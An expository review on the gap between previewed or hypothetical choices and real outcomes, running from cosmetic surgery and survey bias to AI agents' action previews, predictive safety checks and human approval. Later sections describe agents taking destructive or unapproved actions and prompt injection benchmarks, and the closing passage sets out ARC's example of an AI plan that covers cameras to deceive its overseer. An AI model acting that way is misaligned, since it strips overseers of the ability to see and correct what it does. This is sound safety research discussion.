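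In *Preoperative three-dimensional simulation of the breast appearance after wide local excision*, Godden, Micha and colleagues (2024) asked the women a year later how well the information they had received reflected their actual appearance. The three groups gave similar answers, despite the extra confidence the preview had given, and were about equally satisfied with their breasts. The preview had made women feel better informed, but there was no evidence that they were. Cruz's preview seems to have left women disappointed, but this one did not, perhaps because it showed an average result instead of an ideal one.

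### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

Surgeons usually try to match the preview, so a nose that looks like its picture may reflect accurate software or a skilful surgeon. Vorstenbosch and Islur avoided this problem by making their previews after the operations, from old photographs and the details of the implants used. Their low scores may therefore be a better guide to what the software can predict by itself. It doesn't matter to a patient why the result matches the preview, but another surgeon may not achieve the same match. Yamamichi and colleagues warn that less experienced surgeons risk raising hopes they can't fulfil.

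Patients may also adjust to their results. Someone who would have rejected her new nose in a picture may come to like it, and her later satisfaction would then hide the preview's error. But Hutchinson and colleagues found that patients whose surgery was longer ago reported a worse match with what they had expected. This doesn't rule out adjustment, because implants can harden or shift over the years and memories of the preview or consultation fade. The patients without previews had also had their surgery longer ago, on average 30 months compared with 9, so the effects of time and of the preview are hard to separate. Showing patients the original preview again, as Yamamichi and colleagues did, deals with fading memories but not with changing tastes. To detect changes in taste, researchers could ask patients before surgery to rate a range of possible results, including some worse than the preview,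 and later compare each patient's rating of the image closest to her real result with her rating of the result itself.

A preview also changes the standard by which a patient judges her result, so the same good result can disappoint her if the preview was too flattering or pleasantly surprise her if it was cautious. It can change who has surgery, too. The patients at Hutchinson and colleagues' clinic who cancelled after seeing a preview may have benefited from it more than anyone, but a survey of people who had implants can't include them.

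Dissatisfied patients may be less willing to come back or answer questions. In Hutchinson and colleagues' study, 61 of 120 patients returned the survey. If 90% of those 61 had been satisfied, the share among all 120 could have been anywhere from 46% to 95%. Those who replied resembled the others in age, implant size and complications, but nobody knows whether they were equally satisfied. In the cancer trial, 78 of the 106 women still eligible attended the one-year visit. Vorstenbosch and Islur included only patients who came to their six-month appointment.

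### What a satisfied patient can tell us

Suppose a patient rates her current nose 40 out of 100 and the previewed nose 90. Surgery gives her a different nose, which she would have rated 70 if she had seen it in advance. A year later, she rates it 85. Both ratings of the new nose are well above 40, so the decision to operate was right by either one. But the 85 does not show that her rating of the preview was correct, because she never got the previewed nose.

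Her score rose 15 points after surgery, perhaps because she learned something a picture couldn't show her, such as how the nose looks when she laughs. In that case, 85 is closer to her true value, and 70 was a judgment error. Or she may have lowered her standards because she couldn't change the result, and then 70 may be the better guide to what she wanted. We can't tell from a satisfaction score which of these happened.

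High satisfaction after surgery is also weak evidence that the preview was accurate, because patients are often much more satisfied after surgery than before it. In Yamamichi and colleagues' study, average satisfaction with the nose rose from 39 to 75. With a gain that large, a preview can be quite wrong and still lead to the right decision about whether to operate.

The choice of implant is a closer call, and general satisfaction is weak evidence that it was right. A patient sees the result of only one option, like the customer in the RLHS shop who never learned that a cheaper dishwasher would have done. Asking whether she would now choose differently is more informative. In El Sewify and colleagues' review, 84% of patients with previews were satisfied with their breast size. Yet among the 178 who were asked about changing it, 37 wanted to be larger and only 2 smaller. Random errors would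 have left similar numbers wanting each. The previews may have made implants look bigger than they turned out to be, or the patients may have chosen too cautiously. They may also have grown used to their new size and begun to want more.

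## Stated choices compared with real ones

Surgical previews make it hard to separate errors in the picture of the nose from errors in the patient's prediction of how much she will like it. Researchers can separate the two by describing the same outcome to everyone and changing only whether the choice is real. If people say they would give $20 to a charity but give $10 when asked to pay, the description of the charity doesn't explain the difference. This difference between hypothetical and real choices is called *hypothetical bias*.

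Hypothetical bias measures judgment error only if the real choice is the better guide to what a person values. That assumption is reasonable for a shopper spending her own money but doubtful for someone acting under temptation or time pressure. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) cites an experiment in which people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in an imagined one. Someone who took the money might still think afterwards that the hypothetical answer was right.

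### A shock for one mouse or five

Bostyn et al. adapted the dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In their laboratory, each student saw an electric shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After a 20-second countdown, the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine did not actually shock any mice, but the students learned this only afterwards.

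Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students from the same pool read a description of the scene, and 34% said they would not press it. Most students in both groups chose to press, but the share who refused was about twice as high among those who read the description.

The students had also rated how acceptable it was to harm one individual to save several in ten written dilemmas. These ratings predicted their answers to the written mouse dilemma but did not significantly predict what they did in front of the cages. Bostyn et al. conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour. In a commentary, Bialek (2019) disputes that we learn little from such dilemmas.

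These results do not settle that disagreement. The same increase in the ratings multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the written dilemma and by 1.35 in the real one, but the 95% interval for the real dilemma runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Students in the real version also faced the cages a week or two after rating the dilemmas, while the others apparently answered everything in one sitting, which may have made their answers more consistent.

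Students who rated such sacrifices as more acceptable reported less doubt and discomfort about the real decision, but their ratings didn't reliably predict whether they would press the button.

The "real" dilemma was staged, so it depended on students believing in it. Afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Only 12 were completely certain there would be none, and leaving them out did not change the main results. But students who half expected nothing to happen weren't making a fully real choice, and the experiment can't show what they would have done if they had been sure of the shock.

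### Voting on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares those votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Respondents answered questions about invented applicants, who varied in seven characteristics that closely matched those on the leaflets, such as country of origin, education and years in Switzerland.

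In the referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had rejection rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best version of the survey reproduced this difference almost exactly. Across 21 effects of this kind, it was wrong by 2 points on average and by 9 at most. But it predicted an overall rejection rate of 21%, while the actual rate was 37%.

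The survey's errors largely cancelled out in comparisons, as with robot simulators that rank policies well but misjudge their success rates. An official could use the survey to find out whether voters discriminate, but not to predict how many applicants they would reject.

The form of the question also affected accuracy. The table shows how far each version of the survey was from the referendum results, in percentage points, and how many respondents accepted every applicant they saw.

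| How the survey presented applicants | Average error in an effect | Largest error | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at a time, in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two at a time, in short paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One at a time, in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One at a time, in a short paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, respondent must pick one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| The same, with university students and staff | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

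The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, yet responses to it showed no clear penalty for any country of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think people who saw two applicants paid more attention, while many who saw one accepted everybody to save effort. That would explain the missing penalty, because accepting everybody makes every characteristic look unimportant.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Respondents who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the task, but they had twice as many applicants to judge, so they spent about 20% less time on each. They also had more opportunities to reject someone. A person who rejects one applicant in 15 would accept all of ten applicants about half the time, but all of 20 only about a quarter of the time. Some respondents may also have accepted everyone because they didn't want to appear prejudiced.

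The university sample's answers showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. The same questions worked much better with people who resembled the actual voters, so the error had little to do with the choices being hypothetical. Evaluators who are unlike the people affected by a decision can give sincere, careful answers that don't predict how those people would answer.

### What people say they would pay

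For ordinary products, researchers can compare the price people say they would pay with what they pay when the purchase is binding, for instance in an auction. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 115 such comparisons from 77 studies. Stated prices were 21% too high on average, though in 16 of the comparisons they were too low. The average leaves out two extreme results, in one of which people stated an average of $109 but paid $12.

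The real price also depends on the method. In studies that gave participants practice auctions before the binding one, the ratio of stated to real prices was about 20% higher than in studies that gave no introduction. Practice may have taught people to bid less, in which case some of the apparent hypothetical bias in these studies comes from lower real bids.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods were less accurate than asking people for a price outright. In an indirect method, people choose among products that differ in price and other features, and the researcher works out the highest price they would accept. The ratio of stated to real prices was about 11% higher with indirect methods, which many researchers had expected to be more accurate.

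Indirect methods may still be good at measuring what people will pay for one feature. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 comparisons of hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. In many of them, people exaggerated how often they would buy and how much they would pay in total, but not how much extra they would pay for a better version. An experiment with beef steaks and another with salmon showed this pattern.

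A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the value of buying a steak is

c + a − b × price

where c is the general appeal of buying a steak, a is the extra appeal of a tender one (0 for an ordinary steak), and b is how much each dollar matters. The shopper's highest price is the one that makes this value zero. Her probability of buying follows the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so it is 1 / (1 + exp(−value)). Let a be 1 and b be 0.5, and suppose that c is 4 when she has to pay but 6 when she is only imagining it.

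| | Real choice | Hypothetical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price for an ordinary steak | $8 | $12 |
| Highest price for a tender steak | $10 | $14 |
| Extra she would pay for tenderness | $2 | $2 |
| Chance she buys a tender steak at $12 | 27% | 73% |

A butcher could learn from her answers how much more to charge for tender steak, but he would order far too much of it if he relied on them. Haghani and colleagues also describe an experiment that found this kind of error in donations for land damaged by wildfire. Three times as many people agreed to donate when the payment was hypothetical as when it was real.

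Hypothetical choices can also be more or less random than real ones. In the model, this multiplies a, b and c by the same factor, which changes the probabilities but not the prices in the table. A study of doctors who prescribed drugs for alcoholism found that their stated and actual choices matched once the researchers allowed for such a factor.

### Predicting health decisions

Forecasts of demand for a new treatment or test often rely on patients' choices in surveys. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies that compared each person's predicted choice with their actual one. The predictions came from *discrete choice experiments*, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between options with different features.

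The experiments correctly predicted 88% of people's real decisions to accept a service, but only 34% of their decisions to decline. Overall, they predicted 636 of the 844 decisions correctly, or 75%. People accepted in 638 cases, so always predicting "yes" would have produced two more correct predictions than the experiments did.

Overall, the experiments predicted that 83% would accept, and 76% did. That error is fairly small because much larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The rates below are calculated from the counts that Quaife and colleagues report for three of the studies.

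| Service | Predicted to accept | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia screening | 81% | 96% |
| Treatment for latent tuberculosis | 87% | 75% |
| Health checks at a pharmacy | 69% | 27% |

*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) updated the analysis with ten studies. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 89% of people who accepted and 52% of those who declined. The 52% is an improvement on the earlier review, but its 95% interval runs from 32% to 72%. A summary measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, rose from 0.60 in the earlier review to 0.81.

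Even with these better figures, a forecast can be badly wrong when few people want the service. If a share u of patients would really accept, the predicted share is

0.89 × u + 0.48 × (1 − u)

because 48% of those who would decline also count as acceptances. If 80% would accept, the prediction is 81%, which is almost perfect. If only 20% would accept, the prediction is 56%, nearly three times too high. The accuracy figures may themselves change with the service, so this is only an illustration, but it does show that success with popular treatments is weak evidence about unpopular ones.

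Haghani and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about health studies, reporting little or no hypothetical bias in seven of ten. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different standards for success. One of the seven asked people with diabetes whether they would join a lifestyle programme. Its predictions were correct for 36 of the 41 people who joined but only 4 of the 13 who declined.

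Some of these errors are not errors of judgment. A survey may leave out something that matters in the clinic, such as a long wait, so the patient judges an incomplete description. People also fail to do what they sincerely intend. Quaife and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to give up smoking but lights a cigarette when the time comes. Her hypothetical choice may reflect her values better than her behaviour does, but a clinic that based its staffing on such choices would still hire too many people.

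Selection may also have affected the results, because two of the studies that Quaife and colleagues pooled recorded the actual choices of only about a quarter of their survey respondents. None of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested whether people made the same trade-offs between features in reality, so the health evidence is more informative about predicted uptake than about relative preferences.

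### Predicting one's own feelings

People judging a future outcome often have to guess how it will make them feel, which psychologists call *affective forecasting*. Many studies have found that people overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them, an error known as the *impact bias*. They tend to focus on the event and forget what else will occupy them, and they underestimate how quickly they will get used to it.

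The size of the error is disputed. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual question exaggerates it. Suppose a researcher asks a student how happy she will feel in general if she fails an exam. She may think the question is about her feelings about failing. When the researcher later asks how happy she is in general, she may also think about her friends and her weekend. Her forecast then looks too gloomy, although the two answers are about different things. According to the paper, people can accurately predict how intensely they will feel about the event itself.

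Wilson and Gilbert argued in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis behind this claim left out many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly, coded some of them wrongly, and averaged together experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. When the analysis was redone with the exclusions and recoding they recommended, forecasts were still more accurate for feelings about the event, or for feelings right after it, than for general feelings after a delay.

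Levine and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how long their feelings last, but mainly dispute how much people overestimate their initial intensity. *Misestimation of Future Feelings*, a later paper that includes field studies of students receiving exam grades, separates the intensity of a feeling from its frequency and from general mood. Dore et al. (2016), who studied people's predictions of their feelings about the September 11 attacks, note that researchers have studied the mechanisms behind accurate forecasts far less than those behind inaccurate ones.

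A surgeon may therefore get a better forecast by asking a patient how she would feel about a previewed nose than by asking how happy she would be after the operation. If the patient overestimates her pleasure in every possible nose by the same amount, the error can affect whether she has the operation but not which nose she chooses.

### When relative preferences fail too

Comparing options cancels out only the errors that affect all of them equally. In two experiments described by Haghani and colleagues, people overstated how much they would pay for a marginal improvement when the money went to a wildlife campaign, but not when they were choosing a voucher for themselves. The researchers suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and a hypothetical donation costs them nothing. This error comes from one feature of an option, so it doesn't cancel out. In a survey, someone may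 choose a kinder plan over a cheaper one, then reject it when she has to pay for it.

Other features can matter more or less when a choice is real. In an experiment on food additives, taste information had more effect on people who had to buy and eat the product, while health-risk information had more effect on those making hypothetical choices. A safety reviewer who reads about a risk may therefore give it more weight than she would in use, when she experiences the pleasures and inconveniences directly. The weight she gave it while reading may still be the correct one, if she understood the risk better then or forgot about it in use.

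Stakes and familiarity probably matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger gap between stated and real prices for specialty goods, which buyers usually research carefully, than for everyday goods. The gap also rose slightly with a product's value, perhaps because a hypothetical shopper doesn't have to stay within her budget. But it was no larger for innovative products after the analysis accounted for other differences between studies, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the results.

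One study used hypothetical choices to measure consumers' preferences for socially responsible companies. Its forecasts of market shares were very accurate at first, but the real shares later followed patterns that the hypothetical choices could not reproduce. Buyers in a real market learn from what they bought and change their minds, which they can't do in a single survey.

### Making hypothetical choices more realistic

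The most direct remedy, called *incentive alignment*, is to tell participants that researchers will pick one of their answers at random and carry it out, so each answer might cost them money. In one study of a new music streaming service, choices made under this rule were better than hypothetical ones at predicting what the same people did five months after the launch.

A public policy usually can't be delivered to one participant in this way, but researchers can tell people that their answers will influence the decision. Field experiments suggest that people answer truthfully if they think they have more than a weak chance of affecting the policy. But this belief sometimes leads people to misrepresent their preferences to get the policy they want.

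More realistic presentation can reduce the bias. In one experiment, showing shoppers actual food products instead of pictures removed much of it. Letting people choose "none of these" is sensible but not enough to prevent bias. Haghani and colleagues report significant bias in 11 consumer experiments, and eight of those offered that option or a similar one.

Researchers can also correct the answers afterwards. Dividing every stated price by 1.21 would remove the average bias that Schmidt and Bijmolt found, but it would make the estimate worse for products where people understate what they would pay. A better correction uses real choices from the same setting. If a clinic has already offered a similar test, it can take the overall acceptance rate from its records and use the survey to estimate how a shorter wait or a lower price would change that rate.

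The strongest way to get people to choose carefully is to promise to carry out one of their choices, drawn at random, but this can't be done when the outcomes are dangerous. A hospital could promise to try one of the robot delivery routes its ward manager chooses, but it could not promise to cause whichever of two accidents she chose.

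## Agents that preview the effects of an action

When an AI agent asks permission to send an email or delete some files, the person's answer takes effect at once. Her choice is real, unlike a survey respondent's, so hypothetical bias should matter less. But she still has to judge the result before it exists, and how well she can do that depends on what the agent shows her.

### The plan, the action and the result

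An agent can show its plan or the exact action, such as the full text of an email or the command it will run. Neither requires a simulator, but predicting the action's result does.

Suppose the ward manager asks an agent to free up space on the hospital's file server, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old staff rosters. The folder contains a link to the current rosters, which are stored elsewhere. The deletion command follows links, so running it would permanently delete both sets. A language model predicts the result without information about the link.

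| Preview | What the manager sees | What she could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Delete the old rosters to free up space" | She still needs the old rosters for an audit |
| Exact action | The command, including the folder's name and the options for permanent deletion and following links | The agent has picked the wrong folder or will bypass the recycle bin. An expert might ask whether the folder contains links |
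| Predicted result | "412 old rosters deleted, current rosters unaffected" | The deletion covers far more files than she expected |

None of these previews shows her the link. The predicted result is the most dangerous because it reassures her about something an expert might have asked about after reading the command. She would never give up the current rosters to save space, so her judgment is sound and the error comes entirely from the simulator.

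A picture of the folder might not help either. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) notes that different computer states can look almost identical in a screenshot, and it separates what is visible on the screen from saved files, running processes and the hidden state of applications. *R-WoM* (2025) prompts a language model to consider file system changes when it simulates the future, and supplies tutorials to help. But tutorials describe how software usually works, so they don't show what is in one hospital's folders.

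Plans have a different weakness, since the agent may not act on what it wrote. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents often recognise a danger when asked about it directly, but fail to take it into account while carrying out a task. An agent whose plan mentions the risk of deleting linked files may still not look for links.

### Simulating websites with a language model

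Predicting an action's effects is useful for web agents because they can't always undo the action. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket.

An early system for predicting the results of web actions was WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* It works much like the planner in ReQueST, but with descriptions in words:

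1. The agent proposes several actions, such as clicking on "Electronics".
2. A language model describes how the page would change after each one. It can also imagine a further action and describe the page after that.
3. A language model scores each imagined rollout as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0).
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average score, looks at the real page and starts again.

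With GPT-4o as the simulator, the agent's success rate rose from 26% to 37% in 100 tasks on real websites, and from 17.6% to 23.6% on test copies of websites. An agent that could try actions on the copies and then reset them did slightly better, at 26.2%, but an agent can't reset a real shop after placing an order. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the model score the proposed actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared.

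Looking one step ahead worked best. With two or three steps, the model tended to imagine helpful next actions that the predicted page would not have offered. Every option then seemed to lead to success, so the agent had more trouble telling them apart. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that a predicted page should help an agent distinguish the outcomes of competing actions, which is a different goal from reproducing the page accurately.

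### Predicting the next screen

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, built a simulator for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. One model describes in words what an action will change, and another edits the current screenshot to match. They trained both models on recordings of agents using the real programs.

GPT-5 graded the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1, and their average grade rose from 0.60 before training to 0.69 after. In another test, two agents chose their next action from either the real screen or the predicted description. One agent chose the same action in both cases 56% of the time, and the other 47%. Some of the disagreement may come from replacing a picture with text, but a user who relied on these descriptions would often have the wrong idea of what to do next.

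The simulator's predicted screenshots still raised the task scores of all four agents that Guan and colleagues tested, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 points out of 100. Adding the description made all four do worse than with the screenshot alone, and two did worse than with no preview. Guan and colleagues suggest that the two predictions sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up.

### Predictions as a safety check

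Some harmful effects appear long after the action. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of the programming language Python to get one project running. The project works, but system services that relied on the old version break. In the paper's method, a language model predicts the immediate change and the longer-term effect on the task, and checks them against a list of safety rules. If it predicts a violation, it sends the action back to the agent with advice.

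SafePred was tested with GPT-4o as the agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm tests for harmful behaviour on a desktop computer, and WASP hides malicious instructions in web pages. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the rules.

| Safeguard | OS-Harm | WASP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 54.8% |
| Agent is given the rules | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| HarmonyGuard, which checks actions without predicting results | 93.0% | 92.9% |
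| SafePred | 99.0% | 97.6% |

Most of the improvement on WASP came from giving the agent the rules, which requires no prediction. Chen and colleagues also had the safeguards label each step of recorded runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, where prediction should help most, SafePred raised compliance from 41 tasks (93.2%) to all 44, a gain of only three tasks.

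In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check on four newer models. The agents had no predictions, could ask for one, or needed each action to pass a predictive check. On office-style tasks, the compulsory check raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about six times as much text processing. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for one model and fell for the other three.

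Predictions had less effect when they were optional. Agents requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of office runs and in at most 16% of household runs, and the office safety score fell for two of the four models.

In these tests, the same model usually proposed the action and predicted its result, so it could have made the same mistake twice. But using a different model for the predictions didn't solve the problem. One agent's safety score rose by 8 points when it checked its own actions and by only 3 or 4 when another model checked them.

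Zhao and colleagues also checked the predictions against recordings of what agents did next. Several models missed many more risks when they had to look further ahead, even though their overall accuracy did not fall much. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never warns is right 95% of the time.

A rise in the safety score doesn't prove that the predictions were good. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so that the check blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky, one agent's safety score rose from 85 to 90. Its task completion score fell from 82 to 14, so it was getting almost nothing done and had few chances to break a rule.

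The agents' recorded reasoning shows that one agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further, while some agents without predictions had worked out the dangers for themselves.

Even perfect predictions may not help an agent that uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact copy of a game or simulated robot task. In the terms used for human evaluators, this removed simulator error and left only judgment error. Most of the models still did worse on average with the copy than without it, although the GPT-5 models did not. Agents often didn't use the copy, and when they did, they had trouble interpreting what they saw.

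### Are failures in emulated software real?

Developers also use language models to imitate software when they test agents for safety. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built an early system for this, ToolEmu, in 2023. When the agent issues a command, such as a bank transfer, a language model writes a response that the real tool might give. Developers can therefore test the agent without moving money or building a working copy of the bank's software.

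ToolEmu had 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found were realistic. The paper calls the 31.2% they rejected a false positive rate, although that term usually means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. A developer with 100 reported failures could expect about 69 to be worth fixing, but would not know how many failures ToolEmu had missed.

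An emulator may miss many failures. The taxonomy also finds that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. This is consistent with the human reviews, because an emulator can invent some failures and miss others. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so realism may not account for the whole difference.

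*AgentCanary* (2026), which runs real tools in an isolated system, suggests that an emulator could leave out partial failures, where a tool finishes only part of a job and the agent has to recover from the error. For example, a language model emulating the tool might return a success message for a deletion when the real command would have stopped halfway and left the folder in an unexpected state.

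*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the emulator, a language model, instead of the agent. It gives the model the current state of a software environment and an action, then compares the model's predicted result with one computed by a program. This separates the emulator's mistakes from the agent's, which a count of agent failures can't do.

*LITMUS* (2026) avoids emulation by testing agents in a real operating system that it can roll back afterwards. It checks what happened to the system as well as what the agent wrote. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) acknowledges that its executable test environments still can't fully reproduce unreliable tools, ambiguous situations or the pressure to finish a task at the expense of safety. It proposes moving to test versions of real applications, and then to limited real work in which a person approves consequential actions.

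### What people want from previews

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students had it find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. They rated the agent after each task on scales from 1 to 5.

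OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the participants first. Their ratings of how much they wanted to approve its actions averaged 4.65 for that task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One student had told it to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

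The assignment check had higher stakes than the email, but students felt much less need to approve it, probably because they could check the answer before acting on it. Pochampally and colleagues think people care most about approving actions they can't undo and that others will see. They note that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

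When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. For an email, showing the exact message before it is sent would meet most of this demand, because a student can correct the draft without a prediction of how the professor will react. But the study only measured what students wanted and gave nobody a preview, so it can't show whether previews would have led to better decisions.

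Approving individual actions does seem to have some value. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people dealt with 18 agent actions in a simulated day. Some wrote four rules beforehand about what the agent could do, while a human-in-the-loop group decided on actions as they came up. In an initial sample of 94 people, only 16 of whom wrote rules, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group (95% interval 10 to 40). They also approved more of the actions that still reached them, an estimated 67% compared with 40%. Having rules may have made them less careful, but their rules also determined which actions they saw, so this comparison doesn't show cause and effect.

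People don't give every request the same attention, either. Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked an agent's work more or less carefully depending on the stakes, how much time they had and their confidence in the AI. Some noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention. One would check a few functions in an agent's code without reading the rest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

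No published experiment appears to have varied the accuracy of a result preview and measured how well people decide whether to approve the action. It is therefore unclear whether people would notice an inaccurate preview or trust it too much.

Suppose the manager catches half of all harmful actions by reading the exact commands, and a result preview exposes 40% of them, independently of what she would have noticed. If she uses the preview and keeps reading the commands, she misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of harmful actions. If the preview persuades her to stop reading, she misses 60%, which is worse than the 50% she would have missed without it. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the simulator may omit the same hidden link that she overlooks.

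### Dry runs, undo and limits

Some safeguards work even if nobody can predict an action's result. In a *dry run*, the software reports what a command would do without doing it, or carries out the action on a copy. A dry run of the roster deletion would follow the link and list the current rosters among the files to be deleted. The manager might still miss them in a list of 800 files, so showing a total for each folder would help.

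A dry run is reliable only to the extent that it matches the real action. If the hospital tests the deletion on a copy of the server that leaves out the linked folder, the test will miss the same loss that the language model missed. It will also miss the loss of any files added between the dry run and the deletion. An agent can't do a full dry run of an action whose effects depend on other people, such as sending an email to a professor.

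Zhao and colleagues tried running actions instead of predicting their effects. They first ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules. One agent's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as its 85.1 with predictions, and its task completion score was slightly lower. Each dry run showed the effects of a single action, but the agent could still break a rule later. A dry run would have to cover a whole sequence of actions to catch a harmful sequence.

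Undo lets people correct an action after seeing its effects, so they don't have to predict them all. The manager doesn't need to know about the link if she can restore the current rosters when a nurse reports them missing. But someone has to notice the loss while the files are still recoverable, and patients may be affected in the meantime. Guan and colleagues point out that undo in desktop software is limited and depends on the context. Restoring a file is also easier than reversing the effects of an action. If an agent publishes a patient's details by mistake, people who read them will still know them after the page is deleted.

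The hospital can also limit the agent's permissions. If the agent is allowed to delete files only where the old rosters themselves are stored, the server will block it from deleting the current ones, even though nobody knew about the link. Letting the agent move files to the recycle bin but not empty it would make other mistakes easier to reverse. With these limits, some legitimate tasks will need a person's help.

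To limit irreversible actions, someone has to decide which actions are irreversible, and that decision is partly a prediction too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, so engineers can't simply allow clicks and forbid commands. The Python update in SafePred looked like routine maintenance. Allowing only a short list of actions that the hospital knows how to reverse is safer, but it also rules out many harmless ones.

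In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) recommend giving agents more freedom only where there is evidence that people can detect failures and recover from them safely. The evidence in the studies they reviewed was stronger for agents' ability to take more kinds of action than for anyone's ability to check or reverse the results. A hospital could collect some evidence of safe recovery by letting the agent delete a few unimportant files, restoring them from backup and checking that they all came back.

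## Approving AI plans by their predicted results

A hospital can easily test whether an agent's deletions are reversible by checking whether the files were restored. Some AI safety researchers are preparing for systems whose plans people could not check as easily, even after carrying them out. Several of their proposals would keep people in control by blocking any plan whose predicted results are unacceptable.

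### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by controlling a vault. The vault's locks, sensors and machinery can work together in ways too complicated for a person to follow. A model predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A program searches for sequences whose predicted footage looks good, and a person approves a plan if that footage shows the diamond still in place at the end.

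Some plans tamper with the cameras. In this invented example, every prediction is exactly right:

| Plan | Diamond stays in the vault | Cameras show a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 97% | 97% |
| Put a photograph of the diamond in front of each camera | 40% | 99.9% |

In 1,000 predicted films of each plan, the diamond would disappear in about 30 under the first plan and in one under the second, so a person who judged by the films would choose the second. The simulator predicts the pictures correctly, so the error is entirely in her judgment. She would rate the same future much lower if she understood it.

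Comparing predicted footage with real footage can expose a simulator that predicts the wrong pictures, but not a plan that covers the cameras. Suppose the model overestimates the strength of a door. It predicts footage of the diamond still on its stand, but a thief breaks in and the real cameras show an empty stand. The engineers then know that the model was wrong and can retrain it. Similarly, a real flight with a faulty sensor would have exposed the alarms that Boeing's simulation left out. But if the plan covers the cameras and the model correctly predicts what they will show, the real footage matches the prediction. Comparing simulated rollouts with real ones, as robot developers do, would give this model a perfect score, and training it on more camera footage would only make it better at predicting what covered cameras show.

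The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes more generally that a world model's predictive accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether it is safe.

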